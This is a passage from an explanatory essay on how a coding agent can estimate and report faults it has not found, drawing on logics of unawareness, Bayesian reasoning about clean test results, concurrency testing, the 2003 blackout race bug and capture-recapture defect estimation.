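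This is of limited help with self-reports, because the asserter in their logic is idealised and impersonal. Carrara and colleagues explain that if the asserter were the ignorant agent, it would have both a proof of p and a proof that it doesn't know p, which they call puzzling. In the shop example, an outsider with proof could assert that the agent is Rumsfeld ignorant about the race, but the result gives the agent no way to say so itself.

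Some of Fine's limits do not depend on S4. The proof that an agent cannot know its own Rumsfeld ignorance uses only two principles: whoever knows a conjunction knows both halves, and nobody knows a falsehood. A logic that allowed this knowledge would have to drop one of them.

Carrara and colleagues take their examples from science, where researchers state what they don't know so that they can start investigating it. One example is whether anything lies beyond the observable universe. Another comes from the neuroscientist Stuart Firestein, who argues that strategies developed for vision and hearing fail for smell, and that nobody yet has any idea what strategy the brain uses instead. Both seem to be known unknowns, because the scientists can state the question. Firestein can't describe the missing strategy, but he has good evidence that the familiar ones don't work. A coding agent in a similar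 position can usefully report such evidence.

### Three axioms and a triviality theorem

The weak-test agent had considered the race and was still Rumsfeld ignorant about it, so a theory of unawareness must require more than not knowing that one doesn't know. Economists want such a theory because people sign contracts without foreseeing everything that could go wrong. In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) give an example from the economist Oliver Hart's own experience, in which someone has a house built and never considers that city regulations might forbid the driveway.

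The usual economic model lists all the states the world might be in and calls the whole list Ω. An event is a set of states, so "there is a race" is the set of all states with a race in the code. For any event E, K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows E, and U(E) is the set in which it is unaware of E. The sign ¬ in front of a set means all the other states. Dekel and colleagues propose three axioms:

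| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | An agent unaware of E doesn't know E, and doesn't know that it doesn't know E | U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E) |
| KU introspection | An agent never knows that it is unaware of E | K(U(E)) = ∅ |
| AU introspection | An agent unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E | U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) |

They add a standard assumption about knowledge called necessitation, K(Ω) = Ω. It means that the agent always knows whatever is true in every state, such as "either there is a race or there isn't". The result takes four steps:

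- U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)), by AU introspection.
- U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)), by plausibility, applied to the event U(E).
- ¬K¬K(U(E)) = ¬K(Ω), because by KU introspection there is no state in which the agent knows U(E), so ¬K(U(E)) contains every state.
- ¬K(Ω) = ∅, by necessitation.

U(E) is therefore empty, and the agent is never unaware of anything. Replacing necessitation with a different assumption helps little. If an agent that knows one event also knows every event implied by it, then an agent unaware of even one event knows nothing. The third version of the theorem assumes only that an agent aware of E knows a triviality about it, such as "E implies E". Even then, an agent unaware of one event is unaware of every event and knows nothing. No real agent is like this, since even an agent that is unaware of some things can know others, such as how to write a working date formatter.

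In a small example of how such a model goes wrong, a dog barks at human intruders and a cat howls at strange dogs. One night both are silent. Sherlock Holmes infers that nobody came, but Watson misses the significance of the silence and still considers all three states possible: a human intruder, a canine intruder, and none. Watson doesn't know that a human came. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know it, because he considers the state with the human intruder possible, and in that state the dog would have barked and he would have known. The same holds at every higher level, so he seems to be unaware of the human intruder.

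But in this model Watson is unaware of a human intruder only on the quiet night, so the event "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" contains only the state with no intruder. Watson is aware of that event, since in every state he knows that he doesn't know it has happened. The model thus makes him aware of being unaware of a human intruder in particular. Dekel and colleagues call this "completely unreasonable", though they find it quite plausible that Watson knows there is something he is unaware of.

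This theorem is weaker support for "cannot report" than it appears, because Dekel and colleagues assume KU introspection rather than derive it, and KU introspection already amounts to the claim that an agent can't know which risk it is unaware of. Their reason for assuming it is the same as premise 2. If the agent knew that it was unaware of E, that knowledge would bring E to mind, and the agent would no longer be unaware of it. Their example is a doctor who, decades before AIDS appeared, had never imagined such a disease. If somebody had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known at once that she didn't know.

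The theorem is a criticism of the usual model, in which each state serves as both the economist's description of the world and the agent's own. An economist who studies the shop includes states with races in them, but the agent's own picture of the possibilities shouldn't distinguish states with races from states without them. Dekel and colleagues suggest adding "subjective" states, in which a statement the agent has never considered is neither true nor false.

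### Replies to the theorem

Fritz and Lederman object that the proof needs the three axioms to hold in every state of the model, and that nobody has given a reason why they should. Some states only represent what the agent considers possible. To describe someone who hasn't seen that a coin landed heads, a model needs a state in which it landed tails, even if the economist doesn't want to predict what happens after tails. The arguments for the axioms apply to the situations the economist wants to describe, which Fritz and Lederman call the real states.

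Fritz and Lederman also argue that if the axioms hold in the real state and the agent is unaware of something there, at least one axiom must fail in another state. Suppose that in the real state the agent is unaware of the race. By AU introspection, it is unaware of being unaware. By plausibility, it then doesn't know that it doesn't know that it is unaware. In these models, an agent doesn't know something if that thing is false in at least one state it considers possible. So in some state the agent considers possible, it does know that it is unaware of the race, and KU introspection fails there. They construct a three-state model in which all three axioms hold at the real state, necessitation holds at every state, and the agent is still unaware of something.

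Fritz and Lederman prove that two assumptions, even if they hold only at a single state, imply that an agent aware of anything is aware of everything. The first is that an agent aware of "not p" is aware of p, and the second is that an agent aware of "p and q" is aware of both p and q. The proof relies on the models treating logically equivalent sentences as the same event. "There is a sheep and there is no sheep" is then the same event as "there is a black hole and there is no black hole", so an agent aware of the first would have to be aware of black holes. Fritz and Lederman accept that the assumption about "and" may hold for the ability to process a sentence, but they reject it for attending and for having a concept, the kinds of awareness that matter most in the shop example.

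Plausibility also looks doubtful if awareness means attention, because it implies that an agent is aware of everything it knows. The agent in the shop knew about concurrent requests without attending to them.

Other researchers have given up one of the axioms or changed the model. *On the state-space model of unawareness* (Rathke, 2023) classifies these attempts. Some drop AU introspection. The most common approach gives the agent several lists of states, in poorer and richer vocabularies, and assumes it knows logical truths only in a vocabulary it has. *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness* (Rathke, 2024) keeps a single list but changes the definition of knowledge, so that an agent knows nothing in a state where it considers no state possible. Necessitation then fails in those states, which removes the contradiction. This approach has a serious drawback, because in such a state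 the agent knows nothing and is unaware of everything, which is close to the result Dekel and colleagues called trivial.

Fritz and Lederman's reply seems the best of these for the agent in the shop, because it allows that the agent knows a great deal even though the agent misses one thing. None of the replies gives the agent a way to name what it missed.

### Knowledge and credence

These theorems all concern knowledge, but a coding agent usually reports something weaker. When the agent reports 95%, it gives a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 100%. Unlike knowledge, a 10% credence in a claim doesn't require the claim to be true, so the contradiction in Fitch's proof doesn't arise.

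The agent that thought of the race but couldn't test for it is certain that it doesn't know of any race. Its credence in "there is a race and I don't know it" therefore equals its credence that there is a race. If that is 10%, it can report a 10% chance that the function contains a race it doesn't know about. This report is coherent and useful, even though nobody can know the conjunction it contains. It would still be coherent if the figure were 60%.

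An agent that never considered a race condition has no credence in one. If it put 10% on having missed a race, it would have the race in mind, and the race would be a known unknown. But it can have a credence in something broader, such as "this function has a fault I haven't thought of". The shop already has a broad figure of this kind, because an agent that reports 95% confidence leaves 5% for failure and needn't list the causes. The race may show that 5% was too low, but the agent did report some uncertainty.

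### Something unknown, and some particular unknown

The difference between a broad doubt and a particular one comes down to the order of two operators. Let A(x) mean that the agent is aware of x. Then compare:

- K∃x ¬A(x): the agent knows that there is something it is unaware of.
- ∃x K¬A(x): there is something in particular that the agent knows it is unaware of.

Halpern and Rêgo's *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* presents a logic that can express both an agent's knowledge that there is something it is unaware of and its knowledge that it is unaware of a particular thing. Earlier logics of awareness couldn't express the first. If an agent is aware of a statement only when it is aware of everything the statement mentions, it can never know that it is unaware of a particular thing, because it would have to be aware of that thing to know this. But an agent often does know that there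 is something it is unaware of. A family doctor who refers a patient to an oncologist knows that the oncologist is aware of treatments the doctor has never thought of. If the doctor knew which treatments, she would already be aware of them.

Their other example is an investor who hands her money to a fund broker. Both know that the NASDAQ is more likely to rise than to fall tomorrow, but the broker also knows that Amazon is about to announce a huge increase in earnings. The investor has never considered Amazon's earnings, but she knows that the broker is aware of something she isn't, which is a sensible reason to hire him. A coding agent is in her position when a reviewer tells it that the checkout module contains a serious bug and asks it to find the bug. The agent then knows that it has missed something, but not what.

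It may seem suspicious that an agent could know the general statement with no instance to back it up. Fritz and Lederman give a small model that shows how this works. It has four worlds, and in each one the agent can draw only some of the distinctions between worlds 2, 3 and 4:

| World the agent is in | Worlds it considers possible | Worlds it cannot distinguish in thought |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 2, 3 and 4 |
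| 2 | 2 only | 3 and 4 |
| 3 | 3 only | 2 and 4 |
| 4 | 4 only | 2 and 3 |

An agent is unaware of an event if the event includes some but not all of the worlds the agent considers possible. In every world there is some such event, so in world 1, where the agent considers all four worlds possible, it knows that it is unaware of something. To know that it is unaware of a particular event, it would have to be unaware of that event in all four worlds. The event would then have to separate 3 from 4, 2 from 4, and 2 from 3. This is impossible, because each world is either in the event or outside it, so at least two of the three must fall on the same side. The agent therefore knows that it is unaware of some event, but there is no particular event that it knows it is unaware of.

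In Halpern and Rêgo's first logic, under the usual assumptions, an agent either knew that it was aware of everything or knew that it wasn't, so it could never be unsure. This flaw matters for self-reports because most honest agents are unsure. When they have finished the work and can think of nothing else to check, they can't tell whether anything is left.

*Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2009) fixes this by letting different worlds have different languages. An agent can be unsure whether it has missed anything because it considers two worlds possible, one whose language contains only statements it understands and one whose language contains an extra statement. To the agent, the extra statement is only a label for something it doesn't understand. The agent can reason about how many such labels there might be and who else might understand them, and switching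 two labels changes nothing it knows.

A label for an unfamiliar statement can also become more informative. An agent can know that a colleague is aware of some statement it has never thought of, and that the colleague knows it to be true. Halpern and Rêgo note that an agent may eventually know enough about an unfamiliar statement to describe and discuss it. "Whatever a database engineer would check in this function before letting it handle money" is such a description. The agent can write it without having thought of race conditions, and a reader who knows a database engineer can act on it.

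These logics represent knowing and being unsure, but not degrees of belief. In their first paper, Halpern and Rêgo wrote that a full account would also need probability. They expected no intrinsic difficulty in adding it, but hadn't checked the details.

### One hundred modules

The preface paradox shows how broad and particular doubts combine when they have numbers attached. In 1965 the philosopher David Makinson described an author who has checked every statement in a book and believes each one, but apologises in the preface for the errors that surely remain. Each belief is reasonable, yet they can't all be true.

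Suppose a coding agent delivers 100 modules and gives each one a 99% chance of being sound. If the modules fail independently, the chance that all of them are sound is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

so there is about a 63% chance that at least one is faulty. The agent can sincerely report that it has no serious doubt about any module and that the delivery probably contains a fault. The general doubt is large although every particular doubt is tiny. At 99.9% for each module, the chance that all are sound rises to about 90%, and at 95% it falls below 1%.

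This is consistent in terms of probability. A contradiction appears only if the agent treats "99% likely" as "true" or claims to know that each module is sound. If it knew that each of the 100 modules was sound, and could combine that knowledge, it would know that the whole delivery was sound and couldn't also think that it probably wasn't. The agent should keep the 99% estimate and give up the claim to knowledge.

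The 37% figure assumes that faults in different modules are independent, but an agent's oversights often are not. If it forgot about simultaneous requests in one module, it probably forgot about them in the others. Two cases show how much this matters. In both, each module has a 99% chance of being sound, and the expected number of faulty modules is one. If the only possible fault is a shared mistake with a 1% chance of ruining all 100 modules at once, the chance that all are sound is 99%. If exactly one module is always faulty, and each is equally likely to be the one, that chance is zero.

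More realistic cases lie in between. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance of a shared mistake that breaks everything, and separate faults account for the rest of each module's 1%. The chance that all 100 are sound is then about 60%. To choose between 37% and 60%, the agent would have to know how its oversights are related, and it can't learn that by examining each module more closely.

The source of the 99% also matters. If the agent reached it by weighing only the risks it had thought of, neither the 99% nor the 37% accounts for the race. If it comes from a record in which one in a hundred similar modules was faulty for any reason, both numbers already allow for faults the agent never considered.

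## What it is worth to have found nothing

The agent's 95% confidence in the stock function rests on tests that found nothing wrong. How much a clean result should raise confidence in the code depends on the prior probability p, the chance that a defect was there before anyone looked, and the detection probability q, the chance that the check would have found the defect if it was there.

### The risk that survives a clean check

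Suppose 20 of every 100 functions like this one contain a race, so p is 20%. A check that catches 80% of races will find 16 of them and miss 4. It will also find nothing in the 80 sound functions, so 84 functions will have a clean result. Of those, 4 contain a race, or about 4.8%.

The general formula comes from the same count. A clean result can come from a sound function, which has probability 1 − p, or from a faulty function that slipped through, which has probability p(1 − q). The two add up to 1 − pq, so

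P(defect | nothing found) = p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

Here is what three checks of different strength do to the same 20% (the values of q are illustrative):

| Check that found nothing | q | Chance that a race remains |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous purchases with well-placed delays | 80% | 4.8% |
| Simultaneous purchases without delays | 30% | 14.9% |
| One purchase at a time, or no check at all | 0 | 20% |

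The agent's sequential tests can't trigger a race, so q is zero and the formula returns p. Passing those tests leaves the probability of a race unchanged, just as running no tests would. Any area that nobody has examined likewise keeps its prior, and treating it as cleared mistakenly replaces that prior, here 20%, with zero.

The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore right only when q is zero. Any check that could have found the defect provides some evidence by not finding it. The odds form of the formula shows how much. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and a clean check multiplies the odds by 1 − q. With q at 80%, odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 20, which is 4.8% again. (If the check also raises false alarms, with probability f on sound code, the multiplier is (1 − q)/(1 − f), so a check that goes off equally often on good and bad code is worth nothing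 when it stays silent.)

Each additional clean check multiplies the odds again, provided that the checks miss things independently. Two independent checks with a q of 30% lower the 20% to about 11%. Running the same sequential test twice leaves it at 20%.

Often the agent doesn't know q. The agent that sent fifty pairs of purchases to a fast local database might have thought its test had a q of 80%, when the true figure was close to zero because the requests never overlapped. If it had assumed a 50% chance that the test was useless, its overall q would have been 40%, and the remaining risk 13% instead of 4.8%.

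A check can have a low q because it doesn't trigger the fault or because nobody notices the result. In the shop, a test that triggered the double sale could still miss it by checking only the stock figure, which ends at 0 as it should. Many automated tools look for crashes, and the shop's function never crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with faults of this kind, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. These faults rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect, so a tool with a high q for memory errors may have a q near zero for selling an item twice.

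### What a report leaves out

Since q differs so much between kinds of fault, a single figure for "tested" hides most of what matters. Suppose the shop's function could contain five kinds of fault, independently of one another. All the numbers here are invented:

| Kind of fault | p | q of the agent's tests | Chance it remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result in an ordinary sale | 20% | 95% | 1.2% |
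| Wrong handling of bad input | 10% | 90% | 1.1% |
| Payment provider fails to reply | 10% | 75% | 2.7% |
| Server crashes halfway through a sale | 5% | 0 | 5% |
| Two customers buy at once | 20% | 0 | 20% |

If the agent adds up the risk from only the three kinds of fault it tested for, it finds about a 5% chance that something is wrong and sincerely reports 95% confidence. Its arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out the two untested kinds, which account for more than four-fifths of the risk. With all five kinds included, the chance of at least one fault is about 28%, so the confidence should be 72%.

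The table also shows where more work would help. Perfect tests for the first three kinds would raise the confidence only from 72% to 76%. One test with a q of 80% for simultaneous purchases would raise it to 86%. An agent would gain very little from spending another hour on ordinary sales just because it already has tests for them.

### Why ordinary tests rarely trigger a race

Tests that do send several requests at once can still have a very low q. The usual method is stress testing, in which engineers run a program under heavy load, for days or even weeks, and hope that a bad order of steps turns up. But noise in the machine determines which orders occur, and it tends to produce the same ones over and over instead of sampling the possible orders evenly.

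*A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, 2010) describes probabilistic concurrency testing (PCT), a method with a known minimum q. PCT controls the scheduler, the software that decides which thread (a strand of a program that runs alongside others) takes the next step.

The method relies on a bug's depth, which the researchers define as the smallest number of ordering constraints that is enough to trigger it. If a program crashes whenever one thread uses an object before another thread has created it, one constraint is enough, so the depth is 1. The shop's race has depth 2 because request A must read the stock before B writes it, and B must read the stock before A writes it. Any order of steps that meets both constraints sells the item twice.

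To look for bugs of depth d, PCT gives each thread a random priority and always runs the thread with the highest priority that isn't waiting for something. It also picks d − 1 random moments in the run. At each of these moments, the thread that is running drops to a very low priority and the others overtake it. For a program with at most n threads and at most k steps in total, one run triggers a bug of depth d with probability at least

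1 / (n × k^(d−1))

For depth 2, the reasoning is roughly that the thread that has to wait must start with the lowest priority, which happens at least one time in n, and the priority change must fall on the right step, which happens one time in k. The scheduler makes only a few random choices per run. A scheduler that flipped a coin at every step would do far worse on a bug that needs one thread to run undisturbed for a long stretch, because the coin would have to come up the same way every time.

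Two purchases of four steps each make n = 2 and k = 8, so each run has at least a 1 in 16 chance of triggering the race. Finding it takes at most 16 runs on average, and 47 runs will find it with 95% certainty. If all 47 are clean, the formula brings the shop's 20% down to about 1.2%. The real chance per run is 3 in 8, much better than the guarantee, because the race occurs when whichever request goes first loses its priority after its first, second or third step. For a program with two threads and 1,000 steps, the guarantee is 1 in 2,000 per run, and 95% certainty takes about 6,000 runs. A bug of depth 3 in the same program could take six million.

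Burckhardt and colleagues ran several programs with known bugs a million times under heavy load, after a serious effort to tune the load so that it would find them. For the three bugs of depth 2, the share of runs that triggered the bug was:

| Program | Heavy load | Random delays | PCT | Guaranteed minimum for PCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pbzip2, a compression tool | 0 | 0 | 70% | 0.01% |
| Work-stealing queue | 0 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
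| Part of Dryad, a system for distributed computing | 0 | 0 | 16% | 0.002% |

The column for random delays gives reason for caution about MITRE's suggested remedy. A delay widens a race window if it falls inside it, but random delays missed two of the three bugs. CHESS, a systematic tool, found the bugs in the queue and in Dryad after roughly 200 and 1,000 runs respectively, while PCT needed 6 and 35. *Finding and Reproducing Heisenbugs in Concurrent Programs* describes CHESS, which Musuvathi, Qadeer and colleagues built for faults that are extremely hard to reproduce.

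In the queue program, testing under heavy load never covered more than a fifth of the possible pairs of events and reached no new pairs after about 8,000 runs, while PCT eventually covered every pair.

The guarantee has conditions that matter for a self-report. It covers the order of steps in a given test, but somebody still has to supply a test with two purchases. The program also needs a way to detect errors, such as a check that sales never exceed stock. And the scheduler has to control every thread involved, which is difficult when part of the work happens inside a separate database. An agent that never thought of simultaneous customers would give PCT a test with one purchase, and a million clean runs would leave the 20% unchanged.

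### Three million hours

A long record of normal operation is not always better evidence than a test. The blackout of August 14, 2003 is a well-documented example. It cut off power to 50 million people in eight US states and Canada, and one of its direct causes was a silent failure of the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility.

According to *August 14th Blackout*, the official report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, the last valid alarm came in at 14:14. The alarm software then stalled, and it had no alarm for its own failure. At 14:32 a neighbouring company called about a line that had briefly cut out, but FirstEnergy had no record of the outage and its operator dismissed the call. Between 15:05 and 15:41 three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and failed. The operators received no alarms and assumed the lines were fine.

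On an ordinary day that would have been a good inference, because the alarm system had a high q for failed lines. After 14:14 its q was zero, and the operators' estimate of the risk should have gone back to its prior, or higher, given the phone calls. The technical staff made a similar mistake at 15:08, when they restarted the main server. The diagnostics showed every expected process running, so they believed they had fixed the problem. The alarm function was still frozen, and nobody asked the control room whether alarms were coming in.

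The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes how the manufacturer, GE Energy, found the cause. Its engineers went through about a million lines of code and could reproduce the failure only by adding delays to slow the system down. About eight weeks after the blackout, they identified a race condition. Within a window of milliseconds, two processes could gain write access to the same data at once, and the damaged data sent the alarm program into an endless loop. Mike Unum, a manager at GE Energy, said the company tested exhaustively and its systems had run for "in excess of three million online operational hours" without triggering the bug. He doubted more testing would have revealed it.

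Statisticians apply the rule of three to records like this one. After N trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/N. If a system fails with probability r in each hour, the chance of N clean hours in a row is (1 − r)^N. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for r gives about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the rate were higher than 3/N, N clean hours in a row would occur less than 5% of the time.

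For three million hours, the limit is one failure in a million hours. At that rate, a single control room would average more than a century between failures. But GE later sent its patch to more than 100 utilities. If 100 of them each ran one system around the clock, they would log 876,000 hours a year, and the limit would allow nearly one failure a year among them. Even taken at face value, the record couldn't rule out a failure.

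The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and that future use will resemble past use. Pbzip2 ran a million times under heavy load without failing, which puts its failure rate under that load at no more than about three in a million. But a different scheduler triggered the bug in 70% of runs. A clean record limits the failure rate only under the conditions it covers, so a defect that appears only under other conditions can go undetected indefinitely.

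One case shows what happens when the conditions change. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes how engineers at OpenAI traced mysterious crashes in a search service to a race condition in GNU libunwind, a widely used open-source library. Programs use it when they throw an exception, abandoning a task and jumping to the code that handles the error. If a signal from the operating system arrived between two neighbouring machine instructions during that jump, it could overwrite the address the program was about to jump to.

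The window lasts about 10^−10 seconds, and the service received a signal about every 10^−2 seconds of processor time, so each exception had roughly a one in 100 million chance of causing a crash. An overloaded machine threw about 10,000 exceptions a second, enough for a crash every few hours. The bug had been in the library for more than 18 years. OpenAI saw no such crashes until it changed its signal-handling code to use more memory, which apparently let that code reach the vulnerable data for the first time.

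By the rule of three, lowering the limit to one in 100 million takes 300 million clean exceptions. The overloaded machine throws that many in about eight hours. A program that throws one exception a minute would need 570 years, but its owner could sincerely describe the library as proven in use long before then.

### A race that nine years of review missed

Expert review can also have a low q. In July 2026 the security company Qualys disclosed a race condition in XFS, the default filesystem on Red Hat Enterprise Linux and related distributions. According to Qualys' *RefluXFS* (2026), the flaw had probably entered the Linux kernel in February 2017 and was in every mainline and stable version since. It let ordinary users overwrite files they only had permission to read.

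The fault closely resembles the shop's. XFS lets two files share a block on disk until somebody writes to one of them, and then gives the writer a private copy. Before a write, the kernel looks up which block the file uses and whether another file shares it. Sometimes it then has to release its lock briefly to wait for space in a log. When it takes the lock again, it rechecks whether the block is shared, but it uses the block number from the earlier lookup. Meanwhile a second write may have moved the file to a new block. The old block then belongs only to the other file, so the check finds it unshared and the kernel writes into the wrong file. The programmers had thought about concurrency and added a second check, but the check used an out-of-date number. The kernel doesn't crash, and nothing appears in the kernel log.

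Qualys found the flaw with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers first asked the model for something similar to Dirty COW, a well-known earlier Linux flaw, and the first passes found nothing. They then narrowed the request to race conditions, then to the core memory and filesystem code, and finally to the individual filesystems. After several rounds, the model found the race condition and wrote a working demonstration, which the researchers tested on a standard installation. Qualys concluded in a blog post that "direction, not capability, was the constraint".

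The empty passes are as informative as the find. After any of them, the model could have honestly reported that it had searched the Linux kernel and found no such flaw. If a broad pass over so much code had a q of 5% for this race, a reader who had put the chance of the flaw at 20% should have lowered it only to 19.2%. The same model, with the same knowledge, had a much higher q once somebody told it where to look and what to look for.

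Flaws other than race conditions can also have a low probability of detection. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a flaw that the same model found in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers have tested for years with millions of randomly generated files. The flaw dates from 2010 and occurs only when a single video frame is cut into 65,536 slices, while real video uses a handful. Random files had almost no chance of containing such a frame, and human reviewers also missed the flaw.

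### Faults that are not on the list

The table of five fault types showed what the agent had left out, but somebody had to think of the five types. Whoever draws up such a list can add a catch-all category, which sets aside some probability for possibilities not on the list. This puts a number on the general doubt that "this function may have a fault I haven't thought of." If the shop gives the catch-all a prior of 10%, and the agent's tests would catch half of such faults, the overall confidence falls from 72% to 68%. If the tests would catch none of them, it falls to 65%.

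Both numbers in that row are hard to justify. An engineer can work out which tests could trigger a race condition, but nobody can do that for a fault that nobody has described. The q of a catch-all therefore has to come from experience, such as how often similar tests have missed faults that nobody expected. The prior has to come from experience too. People tend to set it too low, and one way to estimate it is from the overlap between the faults that different reviewers find. But leaving the row out sets the chance of an unlisted fault to zero.

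Eventually somebody names one of the unlisted possibilities, and the agent has to add it to its list and assign it a probability. Ordinary Bayesian updating is a method for changing probabilities when an agent learns that something on its list is true or false, but it doesn't cover extending the list. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism, under which the agent keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities when it adds a new one.

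Say the warehouse can't fill an order for the last item, and the shop asks an agent why. The agent thinks of two explanations. It puts 60% on a customer who tampered with the orders and 40% on a clerk who counted one item too many. A reviewer then asks whether two customers could have bought at once. The agent hadn't considered that, and now finds it as likely as everything else put together. Under the rule, the new probabilities are:

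| Explanation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 60% | 30% |
| Miscount | 40% | 20% |
| Race condition | not considered | 50% |

Tampering is still one and a half times as likely as a miscount. The rule is named for the reverse of this step. If the agent later ruled out a race, ordinary updating would remove that row and scale the others back up to 60% and 40%.

An agent that had kept a catch-all could take the probability for a new explanation from there first. If it began with 54% for tampering, 36% for a miscount and 10% for anything else, a new explanation that warranted 8% could come entirely out of the 10%. One that warranted 50% could not, so the probabilities of tampering and a miscount would also have to fall, in the same proportion. The rule fixes only the ratio between the old explanations. It doesn't determine the probability of the new one, which is the number the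 shop most needs.

The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that even the proportions should sometimes change. In one of their examples, you see your partner go into your best friend's house on an evening when your partner was supposed to be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair and are not just good friends. Then somebody suggests something that had never occurred to you, that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday. This new possibility takes a share of the probability, and it also makes an affair less likely compared with a friendship, because it gives good friends a reason to meet in secret.

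The shop's agent could be in the same position. Perhaps it ranked tampering above a miscount because the two orders arrived in the same second, which looked scripted. Once it realises that two honest customers can press "buy" together, the timing no longer suggests tampering. The shop would also have accepted both orders if its records wrongly showed two items in stock. The agent should now consider a miscount more likely relative to tampering, but reverse Bayesianism requires it to keep the old ratio.

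A defender of the rule could split the change into two steps. The agent first adds the new possibility and keeps its ratios, and then reconsiders what the timing of the orders shows. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can separate these steps in general, because a new possibility can change what the old evidence means. They accept the rule under its supporters' assumptions, but deny that rationality always requires it.

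Their objection has practical consequences for a coding agent. The owner's question about two customers should also lower the agent's confidence in the functions that handle gift-card balances and discount codes, and in every other function that reads a value and writes it back, because the agent probably forgot about simultaneous requests there too. Adding a row for race conditions to the stock function's table would not change the confidence figures for those other functions.

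## Estimating the defects that nobody has found

People can sometimes estimate how many faults they have missed, even though they can't describe them. Biologists do something similar when they estimate how many deer live in a forest without catching them all. For software, the evidence comes from the faults that reviewers and tests found, or from how earlier work turned out. This evidence can provide a number for the catch-all category of unidentified faults.

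### Two reviewers and their overlap

Suppose the shop asks two reviewers to read the checkout code separately. The first finds 10 defects, the second finds 8, and 4 defects are on both lists, so together they have found 14. The second reviewer found 4 of the first reviewer's 10, or 40%. If the second reviewer also found 40% of all the defects in the code, the total is about 8 / 0.4 = 20, and about 6 defects remain unseen.

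This method is called capture-recapture. Biologists catch some animals, mark them, release them, and later count how many animals in a second catch have marks. If n₁ and n₂ are the two counts and m is the overlap, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Briand, El Emam and Freimut, in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, derive the formula from each reviewer's probability of finding a defect. If there are N defects, and the first reviewer finds each with probability p₁ and the second with probability p₂, they should find about Np₁ and Np₂ defects, with Np₁p₂ in common. Multiplying the first two counts and dividing by the third gives N.

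The result is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. With 3 defects in common instead of 4, the estimate of unseen defects rises from 6 to about 12, and with 5 in common it falls to 3.

The formula assumes that the reviewers work independently on the same code and that each is equally likely to find any defect. It also assumes that somebody can tell when two reports describe the same defect. If the reviewers describe two of the four shared defects so differently that the shop counts them as separate, the overlap falls to 2 and the estimated total doubles to 40.

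False alarms also inflate the estimate, because a second reviewer is unlikely to report the same nonexistent defect. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, measured this effect on an AI-written, computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They used a simple text search to find places where one file uses a statement from another, then compared the matches with a list taken from the compiled files. Only 81.8% of the matches were real, and the capture-recapture estimate was 1.22 times the true number (1/0.818).

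### Results from software inspections

In 1972 Harlan Mills proposed planting defects in a program and using the share that testers found to estimate how many real ones they had missed. Planted defects tend to be easier to find than real ones, and in 1973 S. L. Basin replaced them with a second tester. In the early 1990s Stephen Eick and colleagues applied the method to design inspections, in which several people read a document before anyone writes the code.

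*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested the method on requirements documents containing 15 to 29 known defects. The readers were professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The researchers formed every possible team of a given size from the readers of each document and compared each team's estimate with the true number of defects.

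With two inspectors, the formula above had a median error of about −45%, so a document with 20 defects would typically get an estimate of 11. With three inspectors, the same model's median error was −34%. With four or more, the best models had median errors of 5% to 16%. Briand and colleagues advise against using the method with fewer than four inspectors unless it has already worked in the same environment.

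The estimates are usually too low because some defects are harder to find than others. Suppose a program has 10 easy defects and 20 hard ones, and each of two reviewers has an 80% chance of finding each easy defect and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. On average, each reviewer will find 10 defects, and the two will have 6.6 in common, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives a total of about 15, half the true total of 30. The overlap on easy defects makes the search look more thorough than it was.

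The best models allow for this. The one that Briand and colleagues recommend uses an estimator called the jackknife, which is based on how many defects only one reviewer found. In its simplest form, the estimated total is the number of different defects found, plus (k − 1)/k for each defect that only one of the k reviewers found. If four reviewers find 14 defects, 8 of which only one reviewer found, the estimate is 14 + 8 × 3/4 = 20. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, a review of the field, found that most evaluations recommended this approach but that there was little experience of using it in practice.

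Because the method usually gives low estimates, Briand and colleagues tried scaling up the estimate for each document by the typical error on the others. For teams of two, this correction roughly tripled the variance of the simple formula's error, making some estimates far too high while leaving others too low.

Even a poor estimate can be better than none. El Emam and Laitenberger studied two-inspector estimates for deciding whether a document needs a second inspection, and found that the best model led to better decisions than never reinspecting. Never reinspecting is a weak baseline, but many teams do no better.

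Inspectors may also have a fair idea of how much they missed, even though they couldn't list the missed defects. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which inspectors estimated what share of the defects they had found, and the median error was zero. Individual estimates could still be wrong, but they weren't consistently too high or too low.

### Faults that leave no trace

If both of the shop's reviewers test only one purchase at a time, neither will find the race, and the estimate of 6 unseen defects won't include it. The formula estimates only how many defects the reviewers' methods could find. Adding ten more reviewers who test in the same way would make the estimate more precise, but it still wouldn't include the race.

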